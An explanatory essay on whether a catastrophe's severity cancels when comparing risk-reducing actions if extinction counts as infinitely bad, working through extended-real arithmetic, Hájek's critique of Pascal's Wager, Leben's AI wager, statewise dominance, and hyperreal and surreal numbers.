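# Does severity cancel when we compare infinitely bad catastrophes?

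## How severity cancels when it is finite, and where the doubt begins

The expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by its severity, meaning how bad it would be if it happened. Risk analysts use this product to compare dangers that differ in both. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of losing 100 lives each have an expected loss of 10 lives. The benefit of a protective action is how much it lowers the expected loss.

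When two actions guard against equally severe catastrophes, severity seems to cancel, so that only the reductions in probability matter. This shortcut is useful to researchers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something about as bad) because estimates of how bad such an event would be differ enormously. If severity is finite, it cancels by ordinary algebra. But some writers hold that extinction would be an infinite loss, greater than any finite loss, and canceling an infinite severity needs a separate justification.

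### The base case

Let S stand for the severity of a catastrophe, counted as a positive amount of loss. The catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening. Action A would lower that chance to 9%, and action B would lower it to 8%. If nobody acts, the expected loss is 0.10S. Action A brings it down to 0.09S, so the benefit of A is 0.10S − 0.09S = 0.01S. The benefit of B is 0.10S − 0.08S = 0.02S. Dividing one by the other gives:

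0.01S / 0.02S = (0.01 / 0.02) × (S / S) = 1/2

Since S / S = 1 for every finite S above zero, A is worth half as much as B however bad the catastrophe would be. The general result, called the cancellation claim, is that when two actions address equally severe catastrophes, the ratio of their benefits equals the ratio of their reductions in probability. The severities must be equal. If A guarded against a catastrophe ten times as bad as the one B guards against, A would be worth five times as much as B.

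Very large numbers make no difference. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a work on decision theory, reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Even a loss on that scale leaves the ratio where it was:

| Severity S (lives) | Benefit of A | Benefit of B | A divided by B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1/2 | 1,000 |
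| 8 billion | 80 million | 160 million | 1/2 | 80 million |
| 10⁵² | 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | 1/2 | 10⁵⁰ |

"Severity cancels" could mean that we can divide the benefits, rank them or subtract them without knowing S. Dividing them shows how many times better one action is than another, which an analyst needs to know when the actions have different costs. If A costs $1 billion and B costs $3 billion, A yields 0.01S per billion dollars and B yields about 0.0067S, so A is one and a half times as cost-effective, whatever S is.

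To conclude that B does more good than A, we need only show that 0.02S is greater than 0.01S, which is true for every finite S above zero. This doesn't require dividing S by S, so a ranking might still be possible where division fails, provided that a larger chance of the loss still counts as worse than a smaller one.

S does not cancel when we subtract. B does 0.01S more good than A, and a government deciding whether to pay the extra $2 billion for B has to know how much that is. If S is 100,000 lives, the extra money saves 1,000 lives in expectation, at $2 million each. If S is 8 billion lives, it saves 80 million, at $25 each.

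Subtraction also comes in earlier, because each benefit is one expected loss minus another. If S is infinite, 0.10S and 0.09S are both infinite, and the usual rules for ∞ leave ∞ − ∞ undefined. The difficulty would then begin before the division S / S. An analyst can subtract the probabilities first and then multiply by S, but that assumes both orders of calculation give the same answer, as they do for finite numbers.

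### Severity in the study of existential risk

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett 2017) built the shortcut into a formula for choosing among ways to reduce global catastrophic risk (GCR), the risk of events that could badly harm or destroy human civilisation. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe ran from $10 billion to infinity, which left little basis for a full cost-benefit analysis. The formula scores each intervention by dividing the reduction in the total probability of catastrophe by the intervention's cost, then multiplying by X, the value that a catastrophe would destroy. Because every score contains the same X, Barrett concludes that its value does not affect comparisons between interventions. Barrett assumes that X is the same by setting a threshold and counting every event above it as an equal loss.

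In a simplified example, Barrett uses the formula to compare a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids with a $1.8 trillion stockpile of food for all of humanity. When nuclear war is among the risks, the stockpile lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ per dollar and the asteroid programme by 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Without nuclear war, the stockpile's figure falls to 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the asteroid programme reduces the probability more per dollar. Barrett does not need a value for X in either comparison.

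*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives extinction a finite severity of 10¹⁶ lost life-years and assumes that $250 billion of spending lowers the risk by 1%. Both figures stay fixed across three models of how likely extinction is, so the results differ only because the probabilities do. Saving a life-year costs between $0.125 and $5 in one model and between $31 and $1,600 in another. If the severity were 10¹² life-years, all these costs would be ten thousand times higher but the ratios between them would be unchanged, so severity cancels when we compare extinction risks with each other. It doesn't cancel when we compare an extinction risk with a smaller one. The range of $31 to $1,600 would become roughly $310,000 to $16 million, which overlaps with the $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year for guarding against a disaster that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people.

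In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard. They write that the risk from a threat is its probability multiplied by its expected severity, and their review deals only with the probability. If the severity of all threats were held constant at human extinction, they remark, the probability would be all one needs to know. When that severity is finite, it cancels if we divide one risk by another, and it doesn't affect their ranking, but it still affects the difference between them. Beard and colleagues also qualify their remark, because some of the studies they reviewed concern lesser events, such as the collapse of civilisation, and others do not specify a severity. Anyone using those probabilities still has to work out how bad the event would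 be.

Seth Baum, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute with Barrett, answered them in a 2020 article, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. In his summary of it, he argues that one cannot study the probability without studying severity. Analysts define an existential catastrophe by a minimum severity, and its probability is the chance that some event exceeds that minimum. This is the chance that the event happens multiplied by the chance that it then does enough damage. The 10% of the base case could be a 20% chance of nuclear war multiplied by a 50% chance that civilisation would not survive one. Action A might then be diplomacy that lowers the chance of war to 18%, for a total of 9%, and action B a programme of shelters and food stores that lowers the second chance to 40%, for a total of 8%, as before. The probabilities therefore already depend on severity,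 but two events that both exceed the minimum can still differ greatly in how severe they are.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, replied that they broadly agreed with Baum, but raised concerns about how far a term like "existential catastrophe" carries a value judgement.

An earlier paper, Baum and Barrett's *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2018), adapts Barrett's formula, observes that X cancels out, and then adds two caveats. The first is that real catastrophes differ in severity. The second is that there is "some debate" about whether X cancels if it is infinite, because X / X = 1 is straightforward for a finite X and less simple for an infinite one. Baum and Barrett name nobody on either side and leave the matter outside the scope of their paper. This is weak evidence of a debate between identifiable camps, but the mathematical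 question is real.

### Four kinds of infinite severity

Extinction is usually called an infinite loss because of the future it would cut off. Baum and Barrett note that Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, and losing those years would be an enormous but finite loss. If humanity could last forever in this universe, or travel to another, the loss might be infinite. They add that any nonzero probability of such a future makes the expected loss infinite. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, takes it as inevitable that humanity will die out, if only because of the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. That suggests a finite loss, but by Baum and Barrett's reasoning, even a 0.1% chance that humanity could last forever would make the expected loss infinite. Greaves also points out that philosophers dispute whether early extinction would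 be enormously bad at all. The claim follows naturally if the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but much less clearly on some other views.

People who agree that the loss is infinite can mean different things by it. A writer may treat the loss as a single indivisible whole. Schell (1982), in *The fate of the Earth*, called the stake in a nuclear holocaust "humanly speaking, infinite", because extinction would end every human purpose at once. Schell offered this as a mathematical analogy and did not construct the loss from smaller ones. An indivisible loss has no parts to compare, so only the rules for infinite numbers could make S / S equal 1.

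The loss may instead be an endless sum of finite losses. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats harm as the total destruction over its whole duration, so harm that lasts forever is infinite. Such a sum contains more information than its total. If one catastrophe causes a loss of one unit a year forever and another causes a loss of two, both losses add up to ∞, yet after any number of years the second catastrophe has caused exactly twice as much loss. Baum and Barrett seem to have something like this in mind when they write that a small permanent loss could be infinite and still be smaller than the loss from a larger catastrophe. An infinite loss of this kind also differs from a finite loss in an infinite world. Tarsney and Wilkinson observe in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that if the universe already contains infinite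 value and our actions have only finite effects, nothing anyone does can change the total.

The average can also be infinite when every outcome is finite. The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble, which works for losses as well as prizes. A fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads, and the loss is 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on, so each of the infinitely many possibilities adds exactly 1 to the expected loss. A catastrophe whose damage followed this pattern would be certain to do finite harm, but its expected severity would be infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes an awkward consequence for the original gamble with prizes: a 50% chance of playing it has the same expected value, +∞, as playing it for certain, and so does a version with every payoff doubled. This kind of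 infinite average differs from Baum and Barrett's small chance of an endless future, where one of the possible outcomes is itself infinite.

Finally, someone may rank extinction as worse than any finite loss without giving it a number. They would accept any finite loss to make extinction less likely. This conflicts with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which rules out one outcome being infinitely worse than another. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* reaches a similar policy by treating harm as infinite: gains are necessarily finite, so no potential gain can balance the risk of ruin, and cost-benefit analysis stops being useful. If severity is only a place in a ranking, S is not a quantity, so S / S has no meaning. The person can still prefer B to A by first checking which action leaves the lower chance of extinction.

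The problem for the base case is clearest when the loss is simply ∞. Schell reasoned that a fraction of infinity is still infinity, and concluded that the mere possibility of extinction is morally the same as the certainty of it. He meant this to stop people from gambling with nuclear weapons, but his reasoning also gives a 10%, a 9% and an 8% chance of extinction the same infinite expected loss. B is then no better than A, and neither is better than doing nothing. *Exceeding Expectations* states the general result, citing 2003 work by the philosopher Alan Hájek. Suppose two options each carry some chance of an infinite payoff, both good or both bad, and no chance of an infinite payoff of the opposite kind. Under expected value theory they are equivalent, even if one chance is much greater than the other.

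## The case that infinite severity does not cancel

The extended reals are the ordinary real numbers plus positive infinity (∞) and negative infinity (−∞). Their arithmetic makes a larger and a smaller chance of infinite loss come out equal, so anyone who measures infinite severity with this system has to conclude that it doesn't cancel. In the base case, they then lose both the ranking of the two actions and the ratio of 1/2.

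### Why ∞/∞ has no value

The base case needs four rules:

- Adding a finite number to ∞ leaves it unchanged, so ∞ + 1,000 = ∞.
- Multiplying ∞ by a positive number leaves it unchanged, so 0.1 × ∞ = ∞ and 2 × ∞ = ∞.
- Multiplying ∞ by zero gives 0, so an outcome with no chance of happening adds nothing to an expected loss.
- ∞ − ∞ and ∞/∞ have no value.

Adding a finite number to ∞, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves it unchanged. This property, called absorption, explains why ∞/∞ has no value. If ∞/∞ were 1, we could work out (2 × ∞)/∞ in two ways and get two different answers. Multiplying first gives ∞/∞, which is 1, but taking the 2 outside gives 2 × (∞/∞), which is 2.

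No other number works either. If ∞/∞ equals c, the same two calculations give 2c = c, so c must be zero or infinite. But swapping the top and bottom of a ratio should give its reciprocal, and swapping them leaves ∞/∞ unchanged, so c × c must equal 1, which rules out zero and both infinities. Similarly, if ∞ − ∞ were 0, subtracting ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ would give 1 = 0.

In the base case, an infinite severity makes almost every expected loss the same:

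| Action | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Expected loss if S is 100,000 lives | Expected loss if S is ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause the catastrophe | 100% | 100,000 | ∞ |
| Do nothing | 10% | 10,000 | ∞ |
| A | 9% | 9,000 | ∞ |
| B | 8% | 8,000 | ∞ |
| Remove the risk completely | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The benefits of A and B are both ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, so we can't divide one by the other or say which is larger.

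Subtracting the probabilities first doesn't help, because 0.01 × ∞ and 0.02 × ∞ are both ∞. Both actions then have the same infinite benefit, and the ratio of their benefits, ∞/∞, is undefined. The order of calculation also matters when severity is infinite, because (0.10 − 0.09) × ∞ is ∞, but (0.10 × ∞) − (0.09 × ∞) is undefined.

The ranking of B above A fails along with the division, because ∞ is not greater than ∞. Adding $1 billion or $3 billion to an infinite expected loss also leaves it at ∞, so a free action and a ruinously expensive one rank equally.

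### Hájek's argument about Pascal's Wager

Philosophers worked out the consequences of this arithmetic while debating Pascal's Wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, reconstructs the argument from three premises: a rational person gives God's existence some positive probability, p; wagering for God brings a reward of ∞ if God exists, and every other outcome has a finite value; and a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected value.

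Wagering for God then has an expected value of p × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is ∞, while wagering against God has a finite expected value. This holds for any p above zero, so the argument should persuade anyone who gives God's existence any chance.

Hájek grants all three premises and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose you toss a fair coin, then wager for God if it lands heads and against God if it lands tails. The expected value of this plan is 1/2 × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is still ∞. If you wager for God only when a die lands on six, the expected value is 1/6 × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is also ∞. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* uses a lottery with a million tickets, in which you wager for God only if ticket number one wins, and this plan has the same infinite expected value as wagering for God outright.

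Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies. Hájek argues that even a person whose coin lands tails has no decisive reason to wager for God, because their expected value is still infinite whatever they do next. In his view, every action is a mixed strategy. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer might still end up wagering for God, and so might someone who takes up devil worship. Hájek supports this step with a principle called regularity, under which a rational person gives zero probability only to contradictions. He adds that the argument doesn't depend on regularity, since the person only has to give some positive probability, for whatever reason, to wagering for God in the end.

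If so, every action has an expected value of ∞, all decisions are equally good, and practical reasoning is useless. Practical reasoning is plainly useful, so Hájek treats this result as a proof by absurdity that decision theory shouldn't use infinite values of this kind. In 1983, the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey had made a similar point about two acts, one with a 99% chance of heaven and the other with a 1% chance. The theory ranks them equally, though anyone who wanted heaven would choose the 99% chance.

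The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie by choosing whichever act makes the prize most probable. Hájek finds this plausible at first sight, but points out that it is an extra principle that Pascal never used. An equivalent rule for catastrophes would be to choose the action with the lowest chance of extinction. This ranks B above A, but without using the expected losses.

### From salvation to extinction

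The argument works equally well for losses. Suppose a government tosses a coin to decide between action B and deliberately causing the catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 54%, which is half of B's 8% plus half of 100%. The expected loss from the coin toss is 0.54 × ∞, which is infinite, just as it is for B alone.

When a loss is infinite, reducing its risk has value only if the risk is removed completely. Lowering the chance from 10% to one in a trillion achieves nothing, but removing the remaining one-in-a-trillion chance is worth infinitely much. Hájek and Jackson describe the same jump for an infinite gain, imagining a dial that controls the chance of salvation. As the dial turns down, the bet remains better than a certain dollar until the chance reaches zero, when its value drops all at once.

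This exception helps very little in practice. A government that dismantled every nuclear weapon would remove the risk of nuclear war, but an asteroid could still cause extinction, so the total expected loss would stay infinite. The tie only requires that no available action eliminates every risk of extinction, so regularity isn't essential, as with the Wager.

It also makes little difference whether we treat extinction as infinitely bad or survival as infinitely good:

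| Value of extinction | Value of survival | Expected value after A | Expected value after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | finite | −∞ | −∞ |
| finite | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| −∞ | ∞ | no value | no value |

When a gamble could bring either ∞ or −∞, its expected value is undefined, so two such gambles don't even tie. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) give the example of a biased coin with a 90% chance of ∞ and a 10% chance of −∞. They regard it as clearly better than a coin with those chances reversed, but expected value theory can't compare the two.

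### Is extinction the worst possible outcome?

Other infinite numbers would avoid the tie. Hyperreal numbers, for example, include infinities of many sizes, and half of an infinite hyperreal number is smaller than the whole. Hájek uses a related system, the surreal numbers, in one of his four repaired versions of the Wager, but he argues that none of the four would suit Pascal.

Pascal wrote that adding one to infinity changes nothing, and that whoever wins the bet wins everything. Hájek takes this to mean that salvation is the best possible thing, so its value must absorb any addition. A surreal infinity such as ω doesn't, because ω + 1 is larger than ω, and ω² is infinitely larger. If salvation is worth ω, some other reward could be infinitely better. Defenders of the Wager must therefore choose between a value that absorbs additions, which makes a coin toss for salvation as good as salvation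 itself, and one that doesn't, which makes salvation less than the best possible reward.

Simple algebra explains part of this dilemma. If doubling a value U doesn't improve it, then 2U = U. Halving both sides gives U = U/2, so a 50% chance of U is as good as U for certain. Absorbing finite additions is a weaker property and needn't have this effect. If we ignore all finite differences, ω + 1 counts as equal to ω, but ω/2 is still infinitely less. Chen and Rubio cite a hyperreal model from Herzberg's *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (2011) that absorbs additions without making all probabilities equivalent.

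Pascal's reason for wanting absorption applies to catastrophes only if nothing could be worse than extinction, which is hard to accept. Absorption would make an extinction that follows decades of torture no worse than a painless one. It would make the death of 8 billion people in a nuclear war no worse than a gradual end in which people stopped having children. Extinction next year would be no worse than extinction in 10,000 years, although humanity would lose all the years in between. Chen and Rubio raise a similar doubt about the Wager when they question whether it is rational to be indifferent between salvation and salvation plus an apple.

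Damnation is a better candidate for the worst possible outcome. Hájek and Jackson observe that someone might give it a value of −∞, which stays the same when we subtract one from it. They don't attribute this view to Pascal, who thought God's justice to the damned was less vast than God's mercy to the saved. A future of endless suffering would resemble damnation more than extinction does, because extinction ends suffering.

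A loss can be complete without making its probability irrelevant. Death is a complete loss for the person who dies, yet patients prefer an operation with a 1% risk of death to one with a 10% risk. So even if extinction ends everything humans care about and nothing could add to the loss, as someone might argue in the spirit of Schell, its probability can still matter. Hájek and Jackson report a similar argument that Jackson and Rogers made in 2019. Jackson and Rogers consider two claims: that a 90% chance of infinite value is better than a 10% chance, and that salvation is the best thing possible. They find the first much more plausible and would give up the second if we can't keep both. Giving up absorption is easier still for extinction, because there is less reason to think extinction is the worst thing possible.

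### Leben's wager about artificial intelligence

The philosopher Leben applies Pascal's reasoning to whether people should create advanced AI in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, a 2020 article in *Philosophy Now*. He begins with the rule that any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite gain. He says "plausible" to exclude very remote dangers, such as the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, producing a black hole that destroys the Earth. Leben considers it plausible that AI will destroy humanity, which he describes as perhaps an infinite loss. The rule would then forbid creating such AI, whatever its benefits.

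Leben then argues that humanity might also go extinct because it had no advanced AI to protect it from other threats. If this is plausible too, each choice carries a chance of infinite loss. He concludes that the two losses cancel, leaving only the finite benefits to compare, and that creating AI is the better choice.

This method can't account for how likely each loss is. Suppose that creating AI carries a 20% chance of extinction and not creating it carries a 1% chance. By Leben's reasoning, we should create it, and we should still create it if the two chances were swapped. With a finite severity S, creating AI would add 0.19S to the expected loss, so not creating it would be better once S was more than about five times the extra benefits. This holds for every larger finite S, and the recommendation reverses only when S is infinite.

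The results are stranger in the base case. A, B and doing nothing all leave a plausible chance of catastrophe, so the infinite losses would cancel and we would choose by finite cost alone. We would then do nothing, because that costs the least. An action would be worth paying for only if it made the catastrophe implausible, and Leben gives no figure for that threshold.

The extended reals don't justify this kind of cancellation anyway. Creating AI and not creating it both have an expected value of −∞, and adding finite benefits to −∞ leaves it unchanged. To make the benefits count, Leben has to subtract one infinite loss from another, but ∞ − ∞ is undefined. He could instead use the benefits as a tie-breaker, but a tie-breaker like Schlesinger's would favour the lower chance of extinction, which in the example means not creating AI. Since the expected values are equal, they give no reason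 to prefer either tie-breaker.

### The objection from statewise dominance

*Evaluating the Infinite* objects that Hájek's equal ranking violates statewise dominance, a point it credits to Askell's *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018). One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some. Many decision theorists treat it as a basic requirement that the dominant option is better.

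We can apply this to the base case by imagining that a random draw from 1 to 100 settles what happens. For now, A and B cost nothing, and B prevents the catastrophe whenever A does:

| Number drawn | Do nothing | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | catastrophe | catastrophe | catastrophe |
| 9 | catastrophe | catastrophe | safe |
| 10 | catastrophe | safe | safe |
| 11 to 100 | safe | safe | safe |

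B is never worse than A and is better if the number is 9. A is never worse than doing nothing and is better if the number is 10. Yet all three options have the same expected loss in the extended reals.

Absorption causes the same trouble when the chance of the infinite outcome is fixed. Chen and Rubio describe three bets on a coin toss. All three pay ∞ on heads, but on tails the first pays 10,000, the second pays nothing and the third loses 10,000. Dominance ranks them in that order, while expected value theory ranks them equally. In a version about catastrophes, two policies each leave a 10% chance of extinction, but one also saves 10,000 lives if humanity survives. On the extended reals, saving those lives makes no difference to the policy's expected value.

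The objection covers fewer cases once actions have costs. If B costs $2 billion more than A, people are slightly worse off under B in the 99 draws where both actions give the same result, so neither dominates. The same limitation applies to Pascal's Wager, which allows religious life to be a burden if God doesn't exist. Wagering for God then doesn't dominate tossing a coin.

Where the objection applies, it is a strong reason to reject the tie, but Hájek rejects the tie too. He used it to show that Pascal's argument is flawed. The tie follows from three assumptions: that infinite severity is the ∞ of the extended reals, that expected values alone determine how good options are, and that a catastrophe can be infinitely bad. The violation of dominance shows that at least one of them is false, but not which one.

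Chen and Rubio want to keep infinite values and expected value theory, and they blame the cancellation on the numbers used to represent infinite value. They argue that the familiar alternatives to ∞ are no better. Cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite sets, also have the absorption property. Ordinal numbers, which describe positions in infinite sequences, can give a different sum when added in a different order. *Evaluating the Infinite* similarly recommends reading most claims of infinite value as claims that the value exceeds every finite level, which leaves open how infinite values compare with each other. On this reading, calling extinction infinitely bad doesn't commit anyone to the extended reals.

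Someone who wanted to keep the tie could question dominance. *Evaluating the Infinite* concedes that some dominance arguments fail in infinite cases. It also abandons the related principle that an option can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes, which the St Petersburg gamble violates even though its prizes are all finite. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, find that statewise dominance can conflict with the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall. Their paradoxes arise because there are infinitely many ways the world might be and possibly infinitely many people. Anyone who counts extinction as the loss of infinitely many future lives should take this conflict seriously. But the base case needs only 100 states and two outcomes, so it is hard to see why dominance would fail there.

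An analyst could also keep ∞ but give up the assumption that only expected values matter, and use dominance to rank B above A even though their expected losses are equal. This would restore the ranking in the costless version of the base case. It wouldn't show that B is twice as good as A, because dominance would give the same ranking if B lowered the chance of catastrophe to 1%. The objection therefore defeats the claim that A and B are equally good, but the ratio of their benefits is still ∞/∞ in the extended reals.

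## The case that it cancels: infinite numbers that can be divided

The tie between A and B depends on absorption, which infinite numbers in the hyperreal and surreal systems lack. In these systems, any infinite number divided by itself is 1. If a catastrophe's severity is such a number, the severity cancels, and A is worth half as much as B.

Mathematicians call a number system a field if it obeys the usual laws of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Foundations of Infinitesimal Calculus* (Keisler 2007) lists these laws, including that every nonzero number a has an inverse, a⁻¹, such that a × a⁻¹ = 1. Dividing by a means multiplying by a⁻¹, so a/a = 1 for every nonzero a, however large. The real numbers form a field. The extended reals don't, because ∞ has no inverse. Multiplying ∞ by another number gives 0, ∞ or −∞, but never 1.

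A field that contains the real numbers and one infinite number S must contain many other infinite numbers. Neither S + 1 nor 2S can equal S, because subtracting S from both sides of S + 1 = S would give 1 = 0, and dividing both sides of 2S = S by S would give 2 = 1. The field must also contain 1/S, an infinitesimal, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Anyone who wants to divide infinite losses therefore has to accept infinitesimals and infinities of many sizes.

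### Building the hyperreal numbers

In 1960 the logician Abraham Robinson used the hyperreal numbers to give calculus a rigorous basis in infinitesimals. We can build the hyperreals from endless sequences of real numbers. An ordinary number such as 5 becomes ⟨5, 5, 5, …⟩, and ⟨1, 2, 3, …⟩ represents an infinite number called ω. We add and multiply sequences position by position, so 2ω is ⟨2, 4, 6, …⟩, ω + 1 is ⟨2, 3, 4, …⟩ and 1/ω is ⟨1, 1/2, 1/3, …⟩.

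Sequences alone don't form a field. Multiplying ⟨1, 0, 1, 0, …⟩ by ⟨0, 1, 0, 1, …⟩ gives zero at every position, but in a field two nonzero numbers never multiply to zero. One of these sequences must therefore count as zero, and we need a consistent way to choose which.

A free ultrafilter makes all such choices at once. It is a collection of sets of positions that we agree to treat as "large", and it follows four rules:

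- For any set of positions, either that set or the set of all the other positions is large, but not both.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.
- No finite set is large.

Two sequences represent the same hyperreal number if they agree on a large set of positions. If the set of odd positions is large, ⟨1, 0, 1, 0, …⟩ equals 1 and ⟨0, 1, 0, 1, …⟩ equals 0. If the set of even positions is large, the values are swapped.

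One hyperreal number is greater than another if its terms are greater at a large set of positions. ω is greater than 1,000 because its terms exceed 1,000 at every position after the first 1,000, and a finite set of exceptions never matters. By the same reasoning, ω is greater than every real number, so it is infinite.

Division also works, because every hyperreal number except zero has an inverse, including the infinite ones. If a sequence doesn't represent zero, its terms are nonzero at a large set of positions. Replacing each nonzero term with its reciprocal and leaving the zeros alone gives a second sequence. The product of the two sequences is 1 at a large set of positions, so it represents the number 1.

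A more general result, the transfer principle, is that every first-order statement true of the real numbers is also true of the hyperreal numbers. First-order statements are about individual numbers rather than sets of them. "Every number except zero has an inverse" is first-order, so it transfers. "Every set of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound" is about sets and is false for the hyperreals.

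As Keisler states the principle, if every real solution of one system of equations and inequalities also solves a second system, then every hyperreal solution of the first also solves the second. The cancellation claim has this form. Every real number S that satisfies S > 0 also satisfies 0.01S / 0.02S = 1/2, so every positive hyperreal number does too.

### The base case with an infinite severity

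If the severity is ω, the expected loss is 0.10ω when nobody acts, 0.09ω after action A and 0.08ω after action B. The benefit of A is 0.01ω and the benefit of B is 0.02ω. Dividing one by the other gives:

0.01ω / 0.02ω = (0.01 / 0.02) × (ω / ω) = 1/2

We get the same benefits whether we subtract the probabilities first or the expected losses first. Tossing a coin between B and deliberately causing the catastrophe has an expected loss of 0.54ω, which is far worse than 0.08ω, so Hájek's tie disappears. The ratio is also the same for any other infinite severity that both actions share:

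| Severity S | Benefit of A | Benefit of B | A divided by B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √ω | 0.01√ω | 0.02√ω | 1/2 | 0.01√ω |
| ω | 0.01ω | 0.02ω | 1/2 | 0.01ω |
| ω + 1,000 | 0.01ω + 10 | 0.02ω + 20 | 1/2 | 0.01ω + 10 |
| 5ω | 0.05ω | 0.10ω | 1/2 | 0.05ω |
| ω² | 0.01ω² | 0.02ω² | 1/2 | 0.01ω² |

S still doesn't cancel when we subtract, but the difference is infinite in every row, which is enough to settle some decisions. Suppose, as before, that A costs $1 billion and B costs $3 billion, and that we count losses in units of $1 billion. After costs, A is worth 0.01ω − 1 and B is worth 0.02ω − 3. B is still infinitely better, and would be at any finite price. The ratio of A's net benefit to B's is now greater than 1/2, but only by an infinitesimal.

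A remains one and a half times as cost-effective as B. If a government has a fixed budget and many programmes like A to choose from, it would do best to buy those. If it can carry out only one of the two actions, it should choose B, whatever the extra cost.

### Adding up endless losses

These calculations assume that the severity is some hyperreal number but don't show how to find it. *Evaluating the Infinite*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, offers a method for losses made up of infinitely many finite parts. The running totals of these parts form a sequence, and the method takes the hyperreal number that this sequence represents as the value of the sum.

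A loss of one unit a year forever has running totals of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so its value is ω. A loss of two units a year has running totals of 2, 4, 6 and so on, so its value is 2ω. If the loss grows by one unit every year, the total is ω(ω + 1)/2. If the loss is one unit only in years 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the total is √ω, rounded down to a whole number.

With this method, finite changes also affect the total. Adding one unit of loss to a single year raises the total by 1, while adding one unit to every year raises it by ω. If extinction next year would be a loss of ω, extinction 10,000 years later would be a loss of ω − 10,000, because people would have lived through the years in between.

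Ord points out that this use of hyperreal numbers is unusual. Mathematicians normally use them to prove standard results and then round every infinite answer to ∞ or −∞, which would make A and B tie again.

The method can also give a value to the St Petersburg gamble. To find the expected loss, we take the possible losses in order up to ω, multiply each by its probability, and add the results. Losses of 2, 4, 8 and so on each contribute 1, so the total is the number of times we can double 1 without passing ω. This is log₂ω, rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than even a billionth of ω.

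A chance p of facing this gamble has p times its expected loss, so A's expected loss is again half of B's. The severity depends on how we do the sum. If we go through the coin tosses one by one, each toss contributes 1 and the total is ω. The ratio is 1/2 whichever method we use, provided we use the same one for both actions.

Doubling every possible loss is less straightforward than doubling the chance of facing the gamble. In the sum by size, the doubled losses of 4, 8, 16 and so on contribute 2 each, but one fewer of them is below ω, so the total is 2 less than twice the original. Ord acknowledges that the method can't cleanly show that a gamble with twice as much at stake in every state is twice as good. He suggests adding up over probabilities instead, though he hasn't fully developed that version. This defect affects comparisons between catastrophes of different severity, but not the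 base case, where only the probability changes.

Ord concludes that we should be very sceptical about applying the familiar rules for ∞ to infinite value. The hyperreals offer a consistent way to describe infinite losses in which severity cancels, so we can't infer that severity fails to cancel just because a loss is infinite. However, his theory doesn't prove that extinction has a hyperreal severity.

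### Surreal utilities

Chen and Rubio reach the same result with the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in the 1970s. Each surreal number is defined by two sets of earlier numbers, and it lies above everything in the left set and below everything in the right set. Two empty sets give 0. Putting 0 in the left set and leaving the right set empty gives 1. Putting 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in the left set, with the right set still empty, gives ω. Putting 0 in the left set and 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on in the right set gives 1/ω.

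The surreal numbers obey the laws of a field, so ω − ω = 0 and ω/ω = 1. This lets us compare gambles that could bring either an infinite gain or an infinite loss, whose expected values are undefined in the extended reals. If survival is worth ω and extinction −ω, doing nothing has an expected value of 0.90ω − 0.10ω = 0.80ω. Action A raises it to 0.82ω and action B to 0.84ω, so A again provides half the benefit of B.

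It also changes the conclusion of Leben's AI wager. A 20% chance of extinction has an expected loss of 0.20ω and a 1% chance has an expected loss of 0.01ω. These losses no longer offset each other, so the lower risk is better whatever the finite benefits.

Chen and Rubio also prove a surreal version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a central result of decision theory. The original theorem starts from a person's preferences between gambles. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can assign a real number, called a utility, to every outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. In the surreal version, utilities and probabilities can be surreal numbers, and there are four axioms:

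- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- A revised continuity axiom: if y ranks between x and z, some surreal probability makes a gamble between x and z exactly as good as y.

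For decisions with finitely many possible states, preferences have a surreal utility representation if and only if they satisfy these axioms. The base case has only two outcomes, so the theorem covers it. The theorem shows that a person who regards extinction as infinitely bad can still maximise expected utility, though it doesn't require anyone to regard extinction that way.

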